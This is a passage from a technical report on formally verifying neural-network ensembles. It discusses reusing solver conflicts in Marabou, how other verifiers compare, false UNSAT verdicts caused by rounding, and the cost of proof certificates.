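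Most recorded conflicts did little to prune the search. In the first test, Marabou recorded about 107 conflicts per image, and the inherited ones closed a branch or fixed a ReLU about eight times. One reason may be that Marabou stores every decision on the way to a closed branch, including those that didn't contribute to the contradiction. Leaving those out would make the conflicts shorter, so they would apply to more branches.

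If the ensemble's members stay fixed, the rules let an operator reuse every earlier conflict in a new query that shrinks the neighbourhood, divides it into parts or raises the lead that F must have. The method passes conflicts only from larger regions to smaller ones, so an operator who starts with a tiny neighbourhood and enlarges it cannot reuse any.

Replacing one corrupted member with another changes the network, so the theorem of Elsaleh and colleagues doesn't apply. But a conflict remains valid if the solver derived it only from the input region and the intact members. For example, if one intact member has the unit ReLU(x − 0.6) and another has ReLU(0.5 − x), the two units can't both have positive inputs at once, whatever the corrupted member does. A conflict becomes unreliable if its derivation used the corrupted member's weights or the condition that C's prediction changes.

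Marabou's certificates could separate the conflicts that remain valid for a new corrupted member from those that don't. A certificate for a closed branch shows how much each constraint contributes to the contradiction. If the corrupted member's constraints and the output conditions contribute nothing, including to any bounds that the solver tightened, the solver can keep the conflict. This would need a new implementation, and the gain might be small. A branch typically closes because it can't produce the required change of prediction, and a new corrupted member invalidates exactly these conflicts.

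Reusing the order of the splits is safer. Splitting a ReLU into its two states never excludes an input, so a poor choice slows the search but can't cause a wrong verdict. Elsaleh and colleagues cite two earlier tools, IVAN and I-IVAN, that reuse successful splits after a change to the network, which is closer to the case of a new corrupted member.

### Other verifiers

Kaulen and colleagues list the seven tools ranked in the 2025 verification competition, in order, as α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox. Marabou was not among them. The organisers scheduled the next results for July 24–25, 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 order may no longer hold.

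A general ranking of verifiers is weak evidence of how they perform on ensembles. Teuber and colleagues' comparison is more relevant because each of its queries involves two networks. Marabou proved almost as many collision-avoidance properties as α,β-CROWN, but on digit data it proved only 10 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 175. The difference was largest on the kind of data that Kovács and colleagues used.

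Moving the model-failure check to another tool takes some preparation but no new theory. The competition's format requires one network and a specification made of alternatives, each a list of inequalities. A user can merge the six members into one network with 20 outputs, ten totals for F and ten for C, and then write each of the 90 pairs of digits as one alternative.

For the convolutional ensembles, it also matters that α,β-CROWN accepts convolutional layers directly and calculates its bounds on a graphics processor. The competition's largest machine had 256 GB of memory, eight times as much as each machine in the ensemble study. Some teams entered their tools for a benchmark based on VGG-16, an image network far larger than any of the digit networks. Their entries suggest that 21,632 ReLUs per member need not prevent a tool from loading the query, but they don't show that the tool could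 solve it.

Another tool, PyRAT, might allow verification with the voting rule that Kovács and colleagues tested. Its developers list softmax among the functions it supports, so it could in principle bound the averaged probabilities directly. However, it is guaranteed to reach a verdict, given enough time, only for ReLU networks. With softmax, it might prove agreement in a small neighbourhood but leave a harder query undecided.

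### Checking an UNSAT verdict

Unlike a false SAT, a false UNSAT gives the user no counterexample to re-run. Rounding can cause a false UNSAT by making the solver close a branch that contains a solution. If the requirement on p in the one-input example is exactly 0.5, only x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 satisfy the query, and an error in the last decimal place is enough to make the solver miss both.

Losing a solution like this would matter little in an ensemble if it were only a near-tie. But rounding errors and programming mistakes can also make the bounds that the solver calculates at the start too tight. The solver then never searches part of the region, which may include inputs with clear disagreements.

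The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they learn that an UNSAT result is wrong only when another tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the wrong result scores as highly as a correct one.

Users of ensembles can construct tests with known answers. If F and C disagree on a test image under the logit sum by more than the tolerance, then a query on any neighbourhood of that image must be SAT, and an UNSAT verdict would reveal a solver fault. The equivalence task checks for the opposite error, since every SAT verdict there is false, so only the first kind of test helps users decide whether to trust an UNSAT verdict. Neither kind can prove a verifier free of errors, since a fault may affect only queries unlike those tested.

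A proof certificate lets a separate program check the verdict itself. Marabou's certificate contains the search tree and a contradiction for each leaf, and the program can confirm both. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, the certificates take up a lot of memory, and Marabou has to switch off some of its optimisations while it records them, which slows down the search.

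The size of a certificate depends partly on the size of the query. If each leaf stores one eight-byte coefficient per equation, a leaf takes roughly 3.7 kilobytes for the 64-ReLU design, and a tree with a million leaves takes 3.7 gigabytes. For the larger convolutional design, a single leaf takes about a megabyte. Recording the tightened bounds would take additional space. A better storage format would reduce these sizes, but no format can keep every certificate short unless NP = coNP.

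The same paper proposes to prove the result for a smaller network instead. An abstraction tool, CORA, merges hidden units with similar bounds and adds a margin that covers the error this introduces. The certificate then consists of a proof that the smaller network satisfies the property and a proof that the margin is wide enough for the result to apply to the original. If the merging is too coarse, the smaller network may have counterexamples that the original doesn't, and the tool has to undo some of the merging. The proposal is work in progress, with no measurements yet of how much it saves.

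The verifier first looks for a verdict without recording anything, and runs again to produce a certificate only if the result is UNSAT. This would already save work in the ensemble study, where most of the model-failure and leave-one-out queries on the designs without convolutions were SAT and so would not need the second run. The first run could use a faster tool that produces no certificates, but Marabou would still have to be able to finish the second.

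Certificates for ensembles without hidden layers take little computation, because an UNSAT verdict needs at most 90 contradictions, each a weighted sum of linear constraints. A short program could check them with exact fractions, which would remove any doubt about rounding. These ensembles would be a natural place to start checking the published UNSAT verdicts.

Even a valid certificate applies to networks that calculate with exact real numbers, but the deployed networks round at every step. To allow for rounding, the query can require F's top digit i to lead by at least some amount t, and search for a digit j that comes within 0.001 of i in C instead of one that overtakes it. An UNSAT verdict then means that i leads in C by more than 0.001 wherever it leads in F by at least t, so rounding errors below 0.0005 in each of C's totals can't change the prediction. Proving the property for the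 rounded calculation would be harder still. Wurm cites a proof by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is complete for PSPACE, a class that contains both NP and coNP.
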